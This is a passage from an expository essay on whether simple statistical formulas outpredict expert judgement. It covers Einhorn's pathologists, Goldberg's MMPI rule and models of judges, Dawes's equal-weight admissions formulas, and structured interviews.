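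Treatment could have made the ratings seem less accurate than they were. If doctors gave the most vigorous treatment to patients with the worst-looking tissue, and it worked, those patients would have lived longer than their slides suggested. Dawes and colleagues discuss a similar argument about violence on a psychiatric ward, where staff may have prevented the attacks that clinicians expected. In Einhorn's study, though, treatment would have had to cancel out the relation between ratings and survival almost exactly for each of the three pathologists. That seems unlikely, because radiotherapy in this period often brought only a partial or short-lived improvement.

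Doctors who later built prognostic scores for Hodgkin's disease relied on facts from outside the slide. The International Prognostic Score was in wide use for 25 years, according to Mandal (2023) in *Advanced-stage cHL International Prognostication Index (A-HIPI)*. It counts how many of seven unfavourable clinical factors a patient has, none of which comes from the tissue. ESMO's *Hasenclever Index for Hodgkin's Disease* lists the factors, which include low albumin (a protein in the blood), low haemoglobin and being male. This history supports mechanical combination, but it also suggests that the slides gave the pathologists rather poor information about survival.

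### Would other pathologists give the same scores?

If experts serve as measuring instruments, it matters whether different experts give similar readings. Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983), in *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, tested this with nine pathologists. They used the Rye classification, which simplifies Lukes's six types to four, and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. For example, if two pathologists each call half of the slides lymphocyte-rich, they will agree on about half by chance. Agreement on three quarters of the slides would then give a kappa of .5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

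The nine pathologists agreed fairly well on whether a slide contained nodules and lacunar cells, a variant of the Reed-Sternberg cell that is typical of nodular sclerosis. They agreed much less on the number of lymphocytes and of abnormal cells other than Reed-Sternberg cells. This is a problem for the idea of using experts to measure features, because the number of lymphocytes was one of the few tissue features that kept its predictive value at Stanford.

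The same difficulty appears with newer methods. *CD163 Immunohistochemistry Is Superior to CD68 in Predicting Outcome* (2014) compared two stains that mark macrophages, large immune cells that engulf debris. Five specialists scored both stains in 88 patients. Their agreement was .70 for CD163 and .50 for CD68, and only CD163 predicted survival. Median survival was 71 months for patients in whom CD163 marked at least 25 per cent of the tissue, averaged over the specialists, and 101 months for the rest. The study still concluded that doctors would need a standardised scoring method before using the stain in practice.

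Scoring errors can't easily explain why Einhorn's formulas predicted survival, because random errors weaken a prediction. The pathologists also can't simply have decided how bad a slide looked and filled in the nine scores to match, because scores that only repeated their overall judgment would have predicted survival no better than that judgment did.

The errors do limit how widely anyone could use the formulas. Einhorn tested them on new patients, but the scores came from the same three pathologists. If a fourth pathologist tended to give higher lymphocyte scores, weights fitted to the original three would produce biased predictions. A hospital would have to train its pathologists to a common standard or refit the weights for each one.

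Some of Einhorn's patients may also not have had Hodgkin's disease. Dige, Johansson and colleagues (1991), in *Hodgkin's Disease in Northern Sweden 1971-1981*, re-examined the tissue of 223 patients with that diagnosis and rejected it in 90 (40 per cent), 56 of whom they reclassified as having other lymphomas. Earlier reviews elsewhere had changed 6 to 47 per cent of diagnoses. Dige and her colleagues attributed most of the changes to later progress in classifying lymphomas. They could not prove that every new diagnosis was right, but the reclassified groups differed in survival as expected.

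Einhorn's patients were diagnosed even earlier, so some of them may have had diseases other than Hodgkin's. These misdiagnoses could have accidentally improved the formulas' predictions. In the Swedish material, the fast-growing lymphomas that pathologists had mistaken for Hodgkin's disease were most common among the cases labelled as having few lymphocytes. Only 8 of the 33 patients originally placed in that category remained there after review. A formula that predicted early death from a low lymphocyte score might therefore have been detecting a different, deadlier cancer. The prediction would still have been useful in 1972, but the same weights might fail in a modern hospital that diagnoses the two diseases separately.

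Given these objections, the study supports a narrower claim than the one Dawes drew from it. Three pathologists scored nine features on slides from patients who went on to die, and those scores contained some information about how long the patients had lived. The severity ratings that the same pathologists made moments later contained very little of that information. To show that experts in general are worse at combining observations than at making them, researchers would need to use more judges, have them predict the outcome itself, and test them against formulas whose weights were not fitted to known outcomes.

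## Psychiatric diagnosis and formulas that copy the judge

Einhorn's pathologists had to score the slides as well as judge them, so it is hard to tell which step went wrong. Studies of psychiatric diagnosis test more cleanly how well experts combine information, because the clinicians received finished test scores and only had to make a diagnosis from them.

They had to tell psychosis from neurosis. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, as in schizophrenia, while neurosis is an older term for conditions such as persistent anxiety or obsessions. Each patient's profile consisted of scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that a clerk can mark with a key. Most of the MMPI's scales measure how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder, and a few detect defensive answering.

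Meehl collected the test profiles of 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, whose staff had diagnosed 47 per cent of them as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because it seemed to favour clinicians, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg explains in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Users of the test believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of the whole profile, which a simple sum of scores would miss.

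### Three scales minus two

Goldberg nevertheless found a simple sum that worked well:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures defensiveness, Pa paranoia, Sc schizophrenia, Hy hysteria, and Pt "psychasthenia", an old name for anxiety and obsessive doubt. A total of 45 or more means a diagnosis of psychosis, and a lower total means neurosis. A patient who scores 50, 70, 80, 65 and 75, in that order, has a total of 60 and counts as psychotic.

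Subtracting Pt from Sc helps predict psychosis, even though Pt alone is almost uncorrelated with the diagnosis. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, gives correlations with the diagnosis of −.03 for Pt and .19 for Sc. The two scales correlate .77 with each other, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common and leaves more of what is specific to psychosis. Ganzach's figures imply that the difference correlates about .32 with the diagnosis, more than either scale does alone. A clinician reading profiles one at a time would find this hard to discover.

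Goldberg had developed the rule on other patients, so Meehl's 861 were new cases. According to the 1989 *Science* article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, the rule classified 70 per cent of them correctly, compared with 62 per cent for the average psychologist and 67 per cent for the best. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The average psychologist's ratings had a validity of .28 and the best psychologist's .39. The rule's validity was .44 in Goldberg's 1970 paper and .45 in the *Science* article.

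The outcome in this comparison was a judgement by hospital staff, who had the MMPI results for 469 of the patients when they made it. That could make any prediction from the test look better than it was. But the staff had not seen the results for 300 patients in three of the groups. The rule's validity in those groups was .45, .46 and .27, and the typical psychologist's was .16, .15 and .20. In one of the other groups, with 92 patients, the typical psychologist did better than the rule, with a validity of .43 compared with .39.

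### Practice and advice

Einhorn's pathologists could not learn from the survival times, and feedback might have helped both them and the psychologists. Leonard Rorer and Goldberg tested this by having judges practise on profiles and check their answers against the diagnoses. According to the *Science* article, none of the judges had reached the rule's 70 per cent after about 4,000 practice judgements. A lack of feedback therefore does not explain why clinicians did worse than a formula on this task.

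Rorer and Goldberg also showed judges the rule's answer for each profile and left them free to use or ignore it. This generally helped the judges, but they still did not outperform the rule, because their mistakes in overriding it for some patients cancelled any gains from overriding it for others.

Dawes recalled that the Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using Goldberg's rule because it made obvious errors. The rule was wrong about three patients in ten, so some of its errors were bound to look foolish to anyone who had met the patient. But dropping it improves diagnosis only if clinicians make fewer errors than the rule does, and none of Meehl's 29 psychologists did.

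### Fitting a formula to the judge

Goldberg's rule required a set of patients whose diagnoses were known, and many organisations have no such records. Goldberg gave the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened. If those ratings had a validity of about .40, could anyone improve on them without following up the callers?

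Goldberg's answer was to fit a formula to the psychologist's ratings. The psychologist rates a batch of callers whose features, such as age and previous attempts, someone has already scored. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings, and the formula rates new callers in the psychologist's place. The calculation does not use outcomes. The formula is a model of the judge, and psychologists call the procedure bootstrapping.

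A formula that copies a judge can be more accurate than the judge, as the example of the imaginary tree inspector shows. Suppose the inspector had also rated the danger of each of the eight trees from 0 to 10.

| Tree | Faults | Inspector's rating | Model's rating | Years it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| B | Lean | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| C | Dead wood | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| D | Dead wood, lean | 4 | 6 | 12 |
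| E | Decay | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| F | Decay, lean | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| G | Decay, dead wood | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| H | All three | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Regression on the inspector's ratings, ignoring the last column, gives:

danger = 2 × decay + 2 × dead wood + 4 × lean

The inspector rated tree A, which had no faults, as more dangerous than tree E, which had a decayed trunk. Perhaps the light was bad or it was late in the day. The model applies the inspector's usual weights every time, so it puts these two trees in the right order. The model's ratings correlate −.64 with years standing, compared with −.55 for the inspector's ratings.

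The model also copies the inspector's mistakes about what matters. This inspector gives lean twice the weight of decay, although decay was a much better predictor. Removing the inconsistency does not correct these weights.

The difference between the inspector's rating and the model's is the residual judgement, the part of a global rating that the named features do not account for. In this example it consists of errors unrelated to how long the trees stood, so the model loses nothing by leaving it out. But the inspector might have rated tree E as safe after noticing sound new wood around the decay. The model would then have left out useful knowledge along with the errors. Whether a model predicts better than the judge it copies depends on whether the residual judgement contains more error or more useful knowledge.

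### The psychologists and their copies

For each of the 29 psychologists, Goldberg fitted a model that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 MMPI scores. He then compared the validity of the models with that of the ratings.

| | Psychologist's ratings | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
| Average | .28 | .31 |
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |
| All 29 sets of ratings averaged | .35 | .33 |

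The most accurate model copied a psychologist who was not the most accurate of the group. Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they were based on, though Dawes and others give the number as 26. In the four exceptions, the model and the psychologist differed by at most about .01.

The gains were also small, averaging .03, but they did not depend on fitting and testing the models on the same patients. When Goldberg fitted models to only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons.

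Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. The average reached .35, and fitting a model to it lowered this to .33. Individual slips largely cancel out in the average, so the model had little inconsistency left to remove. The drawback of averaging is that all 29 psychologists have to read every profile, whereas a model no longer needs the psychologist once it has enough ratings.

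Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested the usual explanation of these results, that a model extracts the expert's sound policy from erratic behaviour. They generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, choosing only the direction of each scale in advance. For the MMPI profiles, the random formulas had an average validity of .30, almost the same as the .31 for the models of the psychologists. The psychologists' views on how much each scale mattered therefore added hardly anything. The models did well because they were consistent and had the directions mostly right.

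### What the copies left out

Meehl's belief that skilled clinicians read patterns in the profile had some support. Goldberg found that the psychologists' residual judgements were slightly related, .08 on average, to the part of the diagnosis that a weighted sum of the scales could not predict. The psychologists seemed to know something that their models did not capture, but it was hard to find out what. When Goldberg tested 65 pattern rules that clinicians commonly used, only one was related to what the sum had missed, and that relation could easily have been chance.

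Ganzach looked for the patterns in the psychologists' ratings instead of in their textbooks. One was the scatter of a patient's scores on the scales linked to psychosis. One patient might score 70 on two of these scales, and another might score 90 and 50. The sums are equal, but the psychologists tended to rate the second patient as more psychotic. This was reasonable, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis in the diagnostic system of the time.

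A formula with Goldberg's five scales had a validity of .44 on Meehl's patients. Adding this measure of scatter and a similar one for the neurotic scales raised it to .46. The improvement was small, but it supports Dawes's view of what experts can contribute. The psychologists had noticed a feature that years of statistical searching had missed, though it was more useful in a formula than in their own judgments.

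### How much accuracy copying adds

Later researchers have pooled many comparisons between judges and their models. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. A 2008 paper with the same title covers 249 tasks.

That gain of .09 is three times as large as Goldberg's, but the results varied so much between tasks that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. They also depended on whether judges received the cues ready-made, as Goldberg's psychologists did, or had to find or assess the cues themselves, as a pathologist does. Karelaia and Hogarth found that residual judgements correlated more strongly with the unexplained part of the outcome when judges assessed the cues themselves (.13 on average, compared with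 .03). They suggest that these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of the formulas. A model of a pathologist may therefore lose more useful knowledge than a model of somebody reading test scores.

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* concludes that copying a judge with a formula slightly improves accuracy under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use the method "blindly" when they have no outcomes to check against. One exception is a group of 181 patients in Goldberg's data, where the typical psychologist had a validity of .20 and the typical model only .13. Bank loan officers predicting bankruptcy are another possible exception, but this is disputed. Without outcomes, an organisation cannot tell whether its own experts are also an exception.

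Unreliable measurement and other flaws in the original studies may have hidden part of the benefit of copying the judge. Earlier pooled analyses had found only a slight average benefit. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, analysed 31 studies in which the judges received no feedback, including Einhorn's, and found a larger benefit after correcting for these flaws. The corrected figures estimate what would happen with better measurements, so a hospital using ordinary records should expect a smaller improvement.

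A formula that copies the judges may help most when the judges know least. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans recruited online to estimate, without feedback, average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world. Some could consult a model of the climate of US cities. Models of the participants' estimates improved accuracy most for the hardest set of cities, those in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. The participants were not climate experts, so the study shows that copying can improve amateur estimates, but not how much it would improve specialist judgement.

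### Learning from the judge or from the outcome

Dawes had already distinguished in 1972 between formulas fitted to outcomes and formulas fitted to judges. The MMPI studies compare the two directly. The average psychologist's judgments had a validity of .28, and a formula that copied them reached .31, while Goldberg's rule, developed from patients with known diagnoses, reached .44. An organisation that has records of outcomes therefore has little reason to model its experts instead.

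Einhorn had such records, so the formulas' weights could correct the pathologists' ideas about which features mattered. A model of the pathologists would have taken its weights from their severity ratings. Those ratings had almost no relation to survival, and removing random error can strengthen a weak relation but cannot create one. Copying would have helped only if the pathologists had weighted the nine features sensibly but applied those weights so inconsistently that their ratings barely reflected them. Fitting a model to their ratings and comparing its predictions with the survival times would have tested this.

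## Graduate admissions and equal weights

Goldberg's rule for MMPI profiles was derived from patients with known diagnoses, and Einhorn's formulas from a hundred known survival times. An organisation with only a few dozen past cases cannot fit weights reliably, but Dawes's study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon suggested that it may not need to. In that study, a formula with no fitted weights predicted students' success better than both the admissions committee and a regression.

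### The Oregon committee

Oregon's psychology department chose its doctoral students by having a committee read and rate applications, which included college grades, letters of recommendation and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test for graduate applicants. In spring 1969, Dawes had the faculty rate the students admitted between autumn 1964 and autumn 1967 whom they knew well enough to judge. The scale ran from 1, for a student who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for an outstanding student. Dawes left out students who had quit for other reasons, such as marriage. Each of the remaining 111 students had between one and 20 raters, with a median of five. Professors' opinions are an imperfect measure of success, but they largely determined what job, if any, a student got afterwards.

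The formulas used three features: the GRE score, the undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the selectivity of the student's college, which Dawes coded in six steps from a published guide. A regression on these features, with weights fitted to half the students, had a cross-validated correlation of .38 with the faculty's ratings. The committee's average rating correlated .19 with the faculty's ratings, and the equally weighted sum of the three features correlated .48.

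Even single features seemed to do as well as the committee. GPA alone had a validity of .21, according to *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the 1971 paper in which Dawes first reported the study. Dawes concluded in the 1971 paper that the committee's attempts to assess other qualities had made its judgement worse.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could compare its ratings with the outcome for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few cases, a correlation of .19 is compatible with a true validity anywhere from about −.24 to .56, so the difference between .19 and .21 is uninformative. The committee's ratings may have been useless or as good as the equal-weight sum.

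The study also included only admitted students, so the committee's lowest-rated applicants were missing. A narrower range lowers a correlation, as it did for the Hodgkin's patients. This probably affected the committee's ratings most, since those ratings had determined who was admitted. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) describes another way that selection distorts the correlations of single features. If a committee relied on a test that didn't predict success, some students would get in with high scores and otherwise weak applications, and they would tend to do badly. High scorers among the admitted students would then do worse than low scorers. A correlation of zero among admitted students can therefore indicate that the test does predict success among applicants.

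A dean had a different objection. The formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only about .4, compared with .2 for the committee, and the dean said that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that accounting for 16 per cent of the variation is better than accounting for 4 per cent, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84 per cent was predictable. The applicants were all bright and about 20 years old, and their careers would depend partly on future events, such as joining a research group that later fell apart.

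### How to work out the validity of a plain sum

Equal weighting makes sense only if the features are on the same scale. GRE scores ran from about 500 to 800 for serious applicants and GPAs from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would make the GPA almost irrelevant. The remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

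Dawes gives the example of one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If the averages are 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25, the first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the GRE and 0.80 below on GPA, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.40 above on the GRE and 0.80 above on GPA, for a total of 1.20, so this applicant ranks higher.

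A short formula gives the validity of such a sum:

validity of the sum = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

Here k is the number of features, r₁ to rₖ are their separate validities, and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of features. The numerator measures how closely the sum moves with the outcome. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sum, which increases as the features repeat more of the same information.

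For the eight street trees, whose three faults were uncorrelated, the formula gives (.78 + .39 + .20)/√3, or .79. Earlier, counting faults gave a correlation of the same size, but negative.

Three features with validities of .4, .3 and .2, each pair correlating .2, are closer to what psychologists usually work with. Their validities add up to .9, and dividing by √(3 + 6 × .2), or 2.05, gives the equal-weight sum a validity of .44. The best possible weights are in the ratio .34 to .21 to .09, so the first feature counts nearly four times as much as the third. Yet these weights raise the validity only to .47. Assigning them in reverse order, so that the weakest feature gets the largest weight, would still give a validity of .36.

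Getting the direction of a feature wrong reduces validity much more. Subtracting the third feature instead of adding it lowers the validity of the equal-weight sum from .44 to .31, and subtracting the first lowers it to .06.

The formula also suggests how three features together could have a validity of .48 at Oregon when GPA alone had a validity of .21. Three features with validities of .21 each would reach only .36 together if they were uncorrelated, but .47 if each pair correlated −.2. Dawes noted that selection tends to produce such negative correlations, since an applicant with poor grades gets in only if something else is strong.

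### Weights drawn at random

In 1971 Dawes still thought that a model predicts better than its judge because it keeps the judge's sound principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom. By December 1972 he had written, "I was wrong." In an experiment that began as a way to keep a research assistant busy, he had been persuaded by formulas with random weights, which fixed only whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

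The random formulas did about as well as the models of the psychologists on the MMPI profiles. In the admissions study they did better, with an average validity of .39, compared with .25 for a model of the committee's ratings. The weights implied by those ratings were apparently no better than random weights with the correct signs.

Dawes and Corrigan repeated the exercise with students at the University of Illinois. Two groups of judges, 80 from Illinois and 41 from Oregon, predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten scores, including test results, college grades, classmates' ratings of extraversion and self-ratings of conscientiousness. All the judges were graduate students themselves. The table gives the validities in each task.

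| Task | Average judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 MMPI scales | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

The comparison with the judges is more convincing in the Illinois study than in the Oregon one, because the Illinois study had far more judges and gave them the same ten scores that the formulas used. No judge at either university predicted the grades better than the equal-weight sum.

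Equal weights are bound to do better than random weights on average. If we average thousands of random formulas, the differences between their weights cancel out and leave the equal-weight sum. This sum predicts the outcome better than a typical random formula does, for the same reason that the averaged ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists were more accurate than those of a typical psychologist.

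The random formulas work because sums of the same features tend to resemble one another. Suppose one person doubles the weight of GRE scores and another doubles the weight of GPA. If the two features are uncorrelated, the totals still correlate .80. If the features correlate .5, the totals correlate .93.

Statisticians call this the flat maximum because accuracy falls only slowly as the weights move away from their best values. Bishop and Trout (2002) write in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* that the principle applies when even the best formula is not very reliable and the best features are reasonably predictive and somewhat redundant. They think most predictions about people meet both conditions.

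### When fitted weights are worth having

An equal-weight sum has no weights to estimate, so a small sample cannot make it less accurate. Regression needs enough cases to overcome this advantage. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per feature explains the Illinois result well. With 90 students and ten features, there were at most nine cases per feature, and equal weights beat regression by .60 to .57.

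The rule explains the Oregon result less well. Half of the 111 students is about 55, or 18 for each of the three features, which should have been nearly enough. But the gap between .38 and .48 may be mostly luck, since a correlation of .38 in 55 new cases has a margin of error more than twice the gap. Weights fitted to all 111 students correlated .54 with the faculty ratings, and the correction for chance described earlier lowers this only to about .52. The Oregon data therefore show that equal weights did well, but not that they did better than properly fitted ones.

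With the MMPI profiles, Goldberg had 861 patients for 11 scales, or 78 per scale, and regression had a validity of .46, against .34 for equal weights. Goldberg's own rule also gives the same weight to every scale it uses, but its validity was .44 because it leaves out six scales and subtracts two of the remaining five. Most of the benefit of the large sample therefore came from learning which scales to use and whether to add or subtract them, and little came from learning the size of the weights.

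In 1975, Einhorn and the psychologist Robin Hogarth studied the general problem of when equal weights predict better than regression weights. The answer depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the features are correlated with one another, as well as on the number of cases. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, tested several methods, including equal weights and weighting each feature by its own validity. They drew samples from large sets of real and artificial data, calculated weights from each sample and applied them to the full set. They recommended one of these simple methods for almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. Nelson, in a thesis at Vanderbilt University, repeated part of their work under a range of conditions chosen to be plausible for social science. The simple methods performed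 quite differently under these conditions, and Nelson advised researchers not to abandon regression.

A school can also compromise between its own fitted weights and a common standard. Dawes and colleagues describe a study that predicted students' performance at 82 law schools from college grades and an aptitude test. The statistician Donald Rubin calculated weights for each school and then moved them part of the way towards the average for all the schools. These adjusted weights generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. With this method, a small school could use evidence from the others as well as its own.

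### When a plain sum fails

Equal weights waste information when one feature is much better than the rest. If three features have validities of .6, .1 and .1, and each pair correlates .2, the equal-weight sum has a validity of .39, compared with .60 for the first feature alone. Dawes ended the 1972 paper by asking how weak a feature can be before adding it with equal weight does harm. Even in the earlier example, a feature with a validity of .2 is too weak, since leaving it out raises the validity of the sum slightly, from .44 to .45.

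When features overlap, it is harder than it looks to tell whether a feature should be added or subtracted. Goldberg's rule predicts better because it subtracts the MMPI's anxiety scale, Pt, even though that scale's own correlation with the diagnosis barely indicated which to do. Dawes and colleagues say it is not typical in this research for a feature's best weight to have the opposite sign from its own correlation with the outcome.

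Any weighted sum needs Dawes's condition that a higher score on a feature predicts a change in the same direction whatever the other scores are. GRE scores probably meet it, since a higher score should be a good sign whether a student's grades are high or low. Features that fail the condition often do so because their best value is in the middle. If applicants with about three years of work experience did best, for example, a formula that rewarded every additional year would wrongly favor those with more. An expert could fix this by scoring how close each applicant is to three years.

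The condition allows features to interact. In the experiment with drawings of ellipses, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying the three dimensions in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of size depended on shape and greyness. The equal-weight sum still correlated .97 with the true values, because increasing any dimension always increased the value.

A weighted sum can also work fairly well when success depends on sharp thresholds. Suppose students succeed only if their ability and motivation both exceed some minimum. With perfect measurements, a department should admit only applicants who pass both minimums, and a sum would be the wrong rule. But real test scores are partly luck, so an applicant who scores just below one minimum may really be above it, especially if their other score is well above its own minimum. Dawes showed that as measurement error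 grows, the best boundary between admitting and rejecting becomes less like a right angle and more like the straight line that a weighted sum produces.

Weighted sums fail completely when features matter only in combination. Suppose a department has one laboratory for animal research and one for statistics, and students do well only if their interests match the laboratory they join. Neither a student's interest nor the laboratory predicts success by itself, and no weighted sum of the two does either, however many cases the department has for fitting the weights. The solution is to score the match itself as a feature, which requires someone who knows the field well enough to think of it.

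### Screening applicants by formula

Dawes and colleagues report that a formula could have eliminated 55 per cent of the applicants whom the Oregon committee later rejected, without eliminating anyone it accepted. Dawes checked this the following year by deceiving the other committee members. They believed they were seeing only applicants above the cut-off, but Dawes also passed on any below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The check shows that the formula could save the committee work, but not that the rejected applicants would have done badly, because they were never admitted.

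Goldberg later changed the formula to the average GRE score plus 100 times the GPA, and told potential applicants what it was. Anyone with a total below 950 (the 1993 chapter prints the figure as 9.50) was advised not to waste time applying, and those above it could look up their chances.

This formula gives GRE scores more weight than GPA, because among serious applicants GRE scores could vary by about 300 points, while GPA multiplied by 100 could vary by only about 100. Dawes's two imaginary applicants would score 1,080 and 1,050, so the one with the higher GRE score would now rank first, reversing the earlier result. Because of the flat maximum, a department will lose little accuracy by choosing simple weights, but the choice can still change which applicants it rejects.

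Few departments went as far as Oregon. In 1979 Dawes knew of four universities that used a weighted sum to select applicants, and all four relied on human judgement to make the final choice among the higher scorers. Later, *The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions* described how members of Harvard's Department of Government tried to study their committee's policies and bring statistical methods into its choices.

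More recently, many departments have removed one of the main features, the admissions test score. Kim and colleagues (2025) report that most programmes at leading research universities dropped test requirements during the pandemic, and that the University of Michigan stopped using the GRE in admissions from autumn 2022. Supporters of such policies argue that the test disproportionately harms applicants from underrepresented groups. The loss in predictive accuracy depends on how much the test adds to the remaining features. In the three-feature example, dropping the feature with a validity of .3 lowers the validity of the equal-weight sum from .44 to .39, a bigger loss than that from using equal weights instead of the best ones.

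### Choosing, coding and combining

Dawes used the admissions study in the same article that made Einhorn's pathologists well known, and concluded from both studies that people choose and code information better than they integrate it. Dawes and Corrigan had already advised people to "decide what variables to look at and then know how to add."

The admissions research supports the claim about integration, though mainly through the Illinois study, since the Oregon committee's result rests on only 23 students. At Illinois, 80 judges had the same scores as the formula, and all of them predicted less accurately than a plain sum. The judges were graduate students rather than experienced admissions officers. They may also have known little about how widely each score varied or how well it predicted grades, which they would have needed to know to weigh a high test score against a low GPA sensibly.

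The evidence on whether people choose features well is mixed. People chose grades, test scores and the selectivity of the college, and these features were good enough that even random weights worked. But they were the conventional choices, and nobody compared them with a list drawn up by people who knew nothing about graduate study. The committee could also choose other features from the applications. If Dawes was right in 1971 that this extra information made its ratings worse, the committee either chose poor features or used good ones badly. Nobody scored the letters of recommendation separately to find out which.

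The study provides almost no evidence about coding. The committee did not produce the GRE scores, and Dawes took the selectivity ratings from a guidebook. GPA is a partial exception because, as Dawes and colleagues point out, it is an average of many subjective judgements. Dozens of teachers each grade a specific piece of work, and a registrar averages the results by rule. That resembles Einhorn's division of labour, but the applicants' college teachers did the coding, not the committee whose judgement the study tested.

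Dawes's other main example separated the roles more clearly. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil-liberties and minority groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and arrived at three features, which were the chance of stopping someone from firing back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on these features but were not asked which bullet was best. Since the policymakers could not agree on the weights, the psychologists weighted the features equally. The bullet with the best total had more stopping power than the standard one and a lower risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

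The Denver case shows that experts can code the observations while somebody else adds up the scores, and that this can settle a bitter dispute. It does not show that the experts coded accurately, because the psychologists had no later record of shootings to check the scores against. The choice of weights also mattered little. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have selected one of those eight.

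Experts can also fail at observation, which Dawes thought they did well. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells an experience from Dawes's early career, in which psychiatrists kept a man in a secure ward for the "delusion" that he was growing breasts. They suspected that the recent death of a parent had caused it. After six weeks, somebody asked the man to take off his shirt and found that he had a genetic condition and was growing breasts. A better way of combining the evidence would not have helped the psychiatrists, because they had not yet looked at his chest.

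## Interviews: does an overall impression add anything to the parts?

Nobody at Oregon scored the letters of recommendation separately, so Dawes could not tell whether the admissions committee had noticed anything useful in them. A structured interview avoids this problem because the interviewer asks every candidate the same prepared questions, scores their answers on several named traits, and then gives an overall rating. Einhorn's pathologists likewise scored separate features of each slide before giving an overall rating. An employer can later compare both the trait scores and the overall rating with how well people did the job.

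Yoav Ganzach, who had found the scatter pattern in the psychologists' MMPI ratings, made this comparison with two colleagues, Kluger and Klayman, in 2000. *Making decisions from an interview* used a large database of structured-interview ratings and a relevant later outcome. A rule that combined the trait ratings predicted the outcome clearly better than the interviewers' global judgement did, as Einhorn would have expected. But the rule and the global judgement together predicted it best, so the interviewers' overall impressions must have contained information the rule had missed.

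Testing whether an overall rating improves a formula takes many cases, because the rating can usually add only a little. If it raised the validity from .30 to .32, for example, a researcher would need more than 500 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Einhorn's 193 patients were enough to show that a formula could predict survival, but too few to detect a gain of that size.

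### Testing for residual judgement

Comparing the validity of a global rating with that of a formula shows which to use if an organisation can use only one, but not whether the rating contains information the formula lacks. To test that, a researcher fits one formula to the named features and another to the same features plus the global rating, then compares how well the two predict new cases.

If the formula with the rating predicts better, the interviewers' residual judgement contains useful knowledge as well as error. The result depends on how closely the rating follows the formula. A rating adds nothing when

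validity of the rating = validity of the formula × correlation between the two

Suppose a formula has a validity of .30 and an interviewer's overall rating has a validity of .25. If the two correlate .83, the rating's validity is what we would expect from its correlation with the formula, and adding the rating doesn't improve prediction. If they correlate only .50, that correlation accounts for a validity of .15, and the rest comes from the interviewer. The best combination of the two then has a validity of .32.

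The sign of the rating's weight matters too. If a rating has no validity but correlates .50 with a formula whose validity is .20, adding it would raise the validity to .23, but only because regression would give the rating a negative weight. Among candidates with equal formula scores, those who impressed the interviewer more would tend to do worse. That would be useful evidence of a bias in the interviewer's judgement, but hardly a reason to trust the interviewer's intuition.

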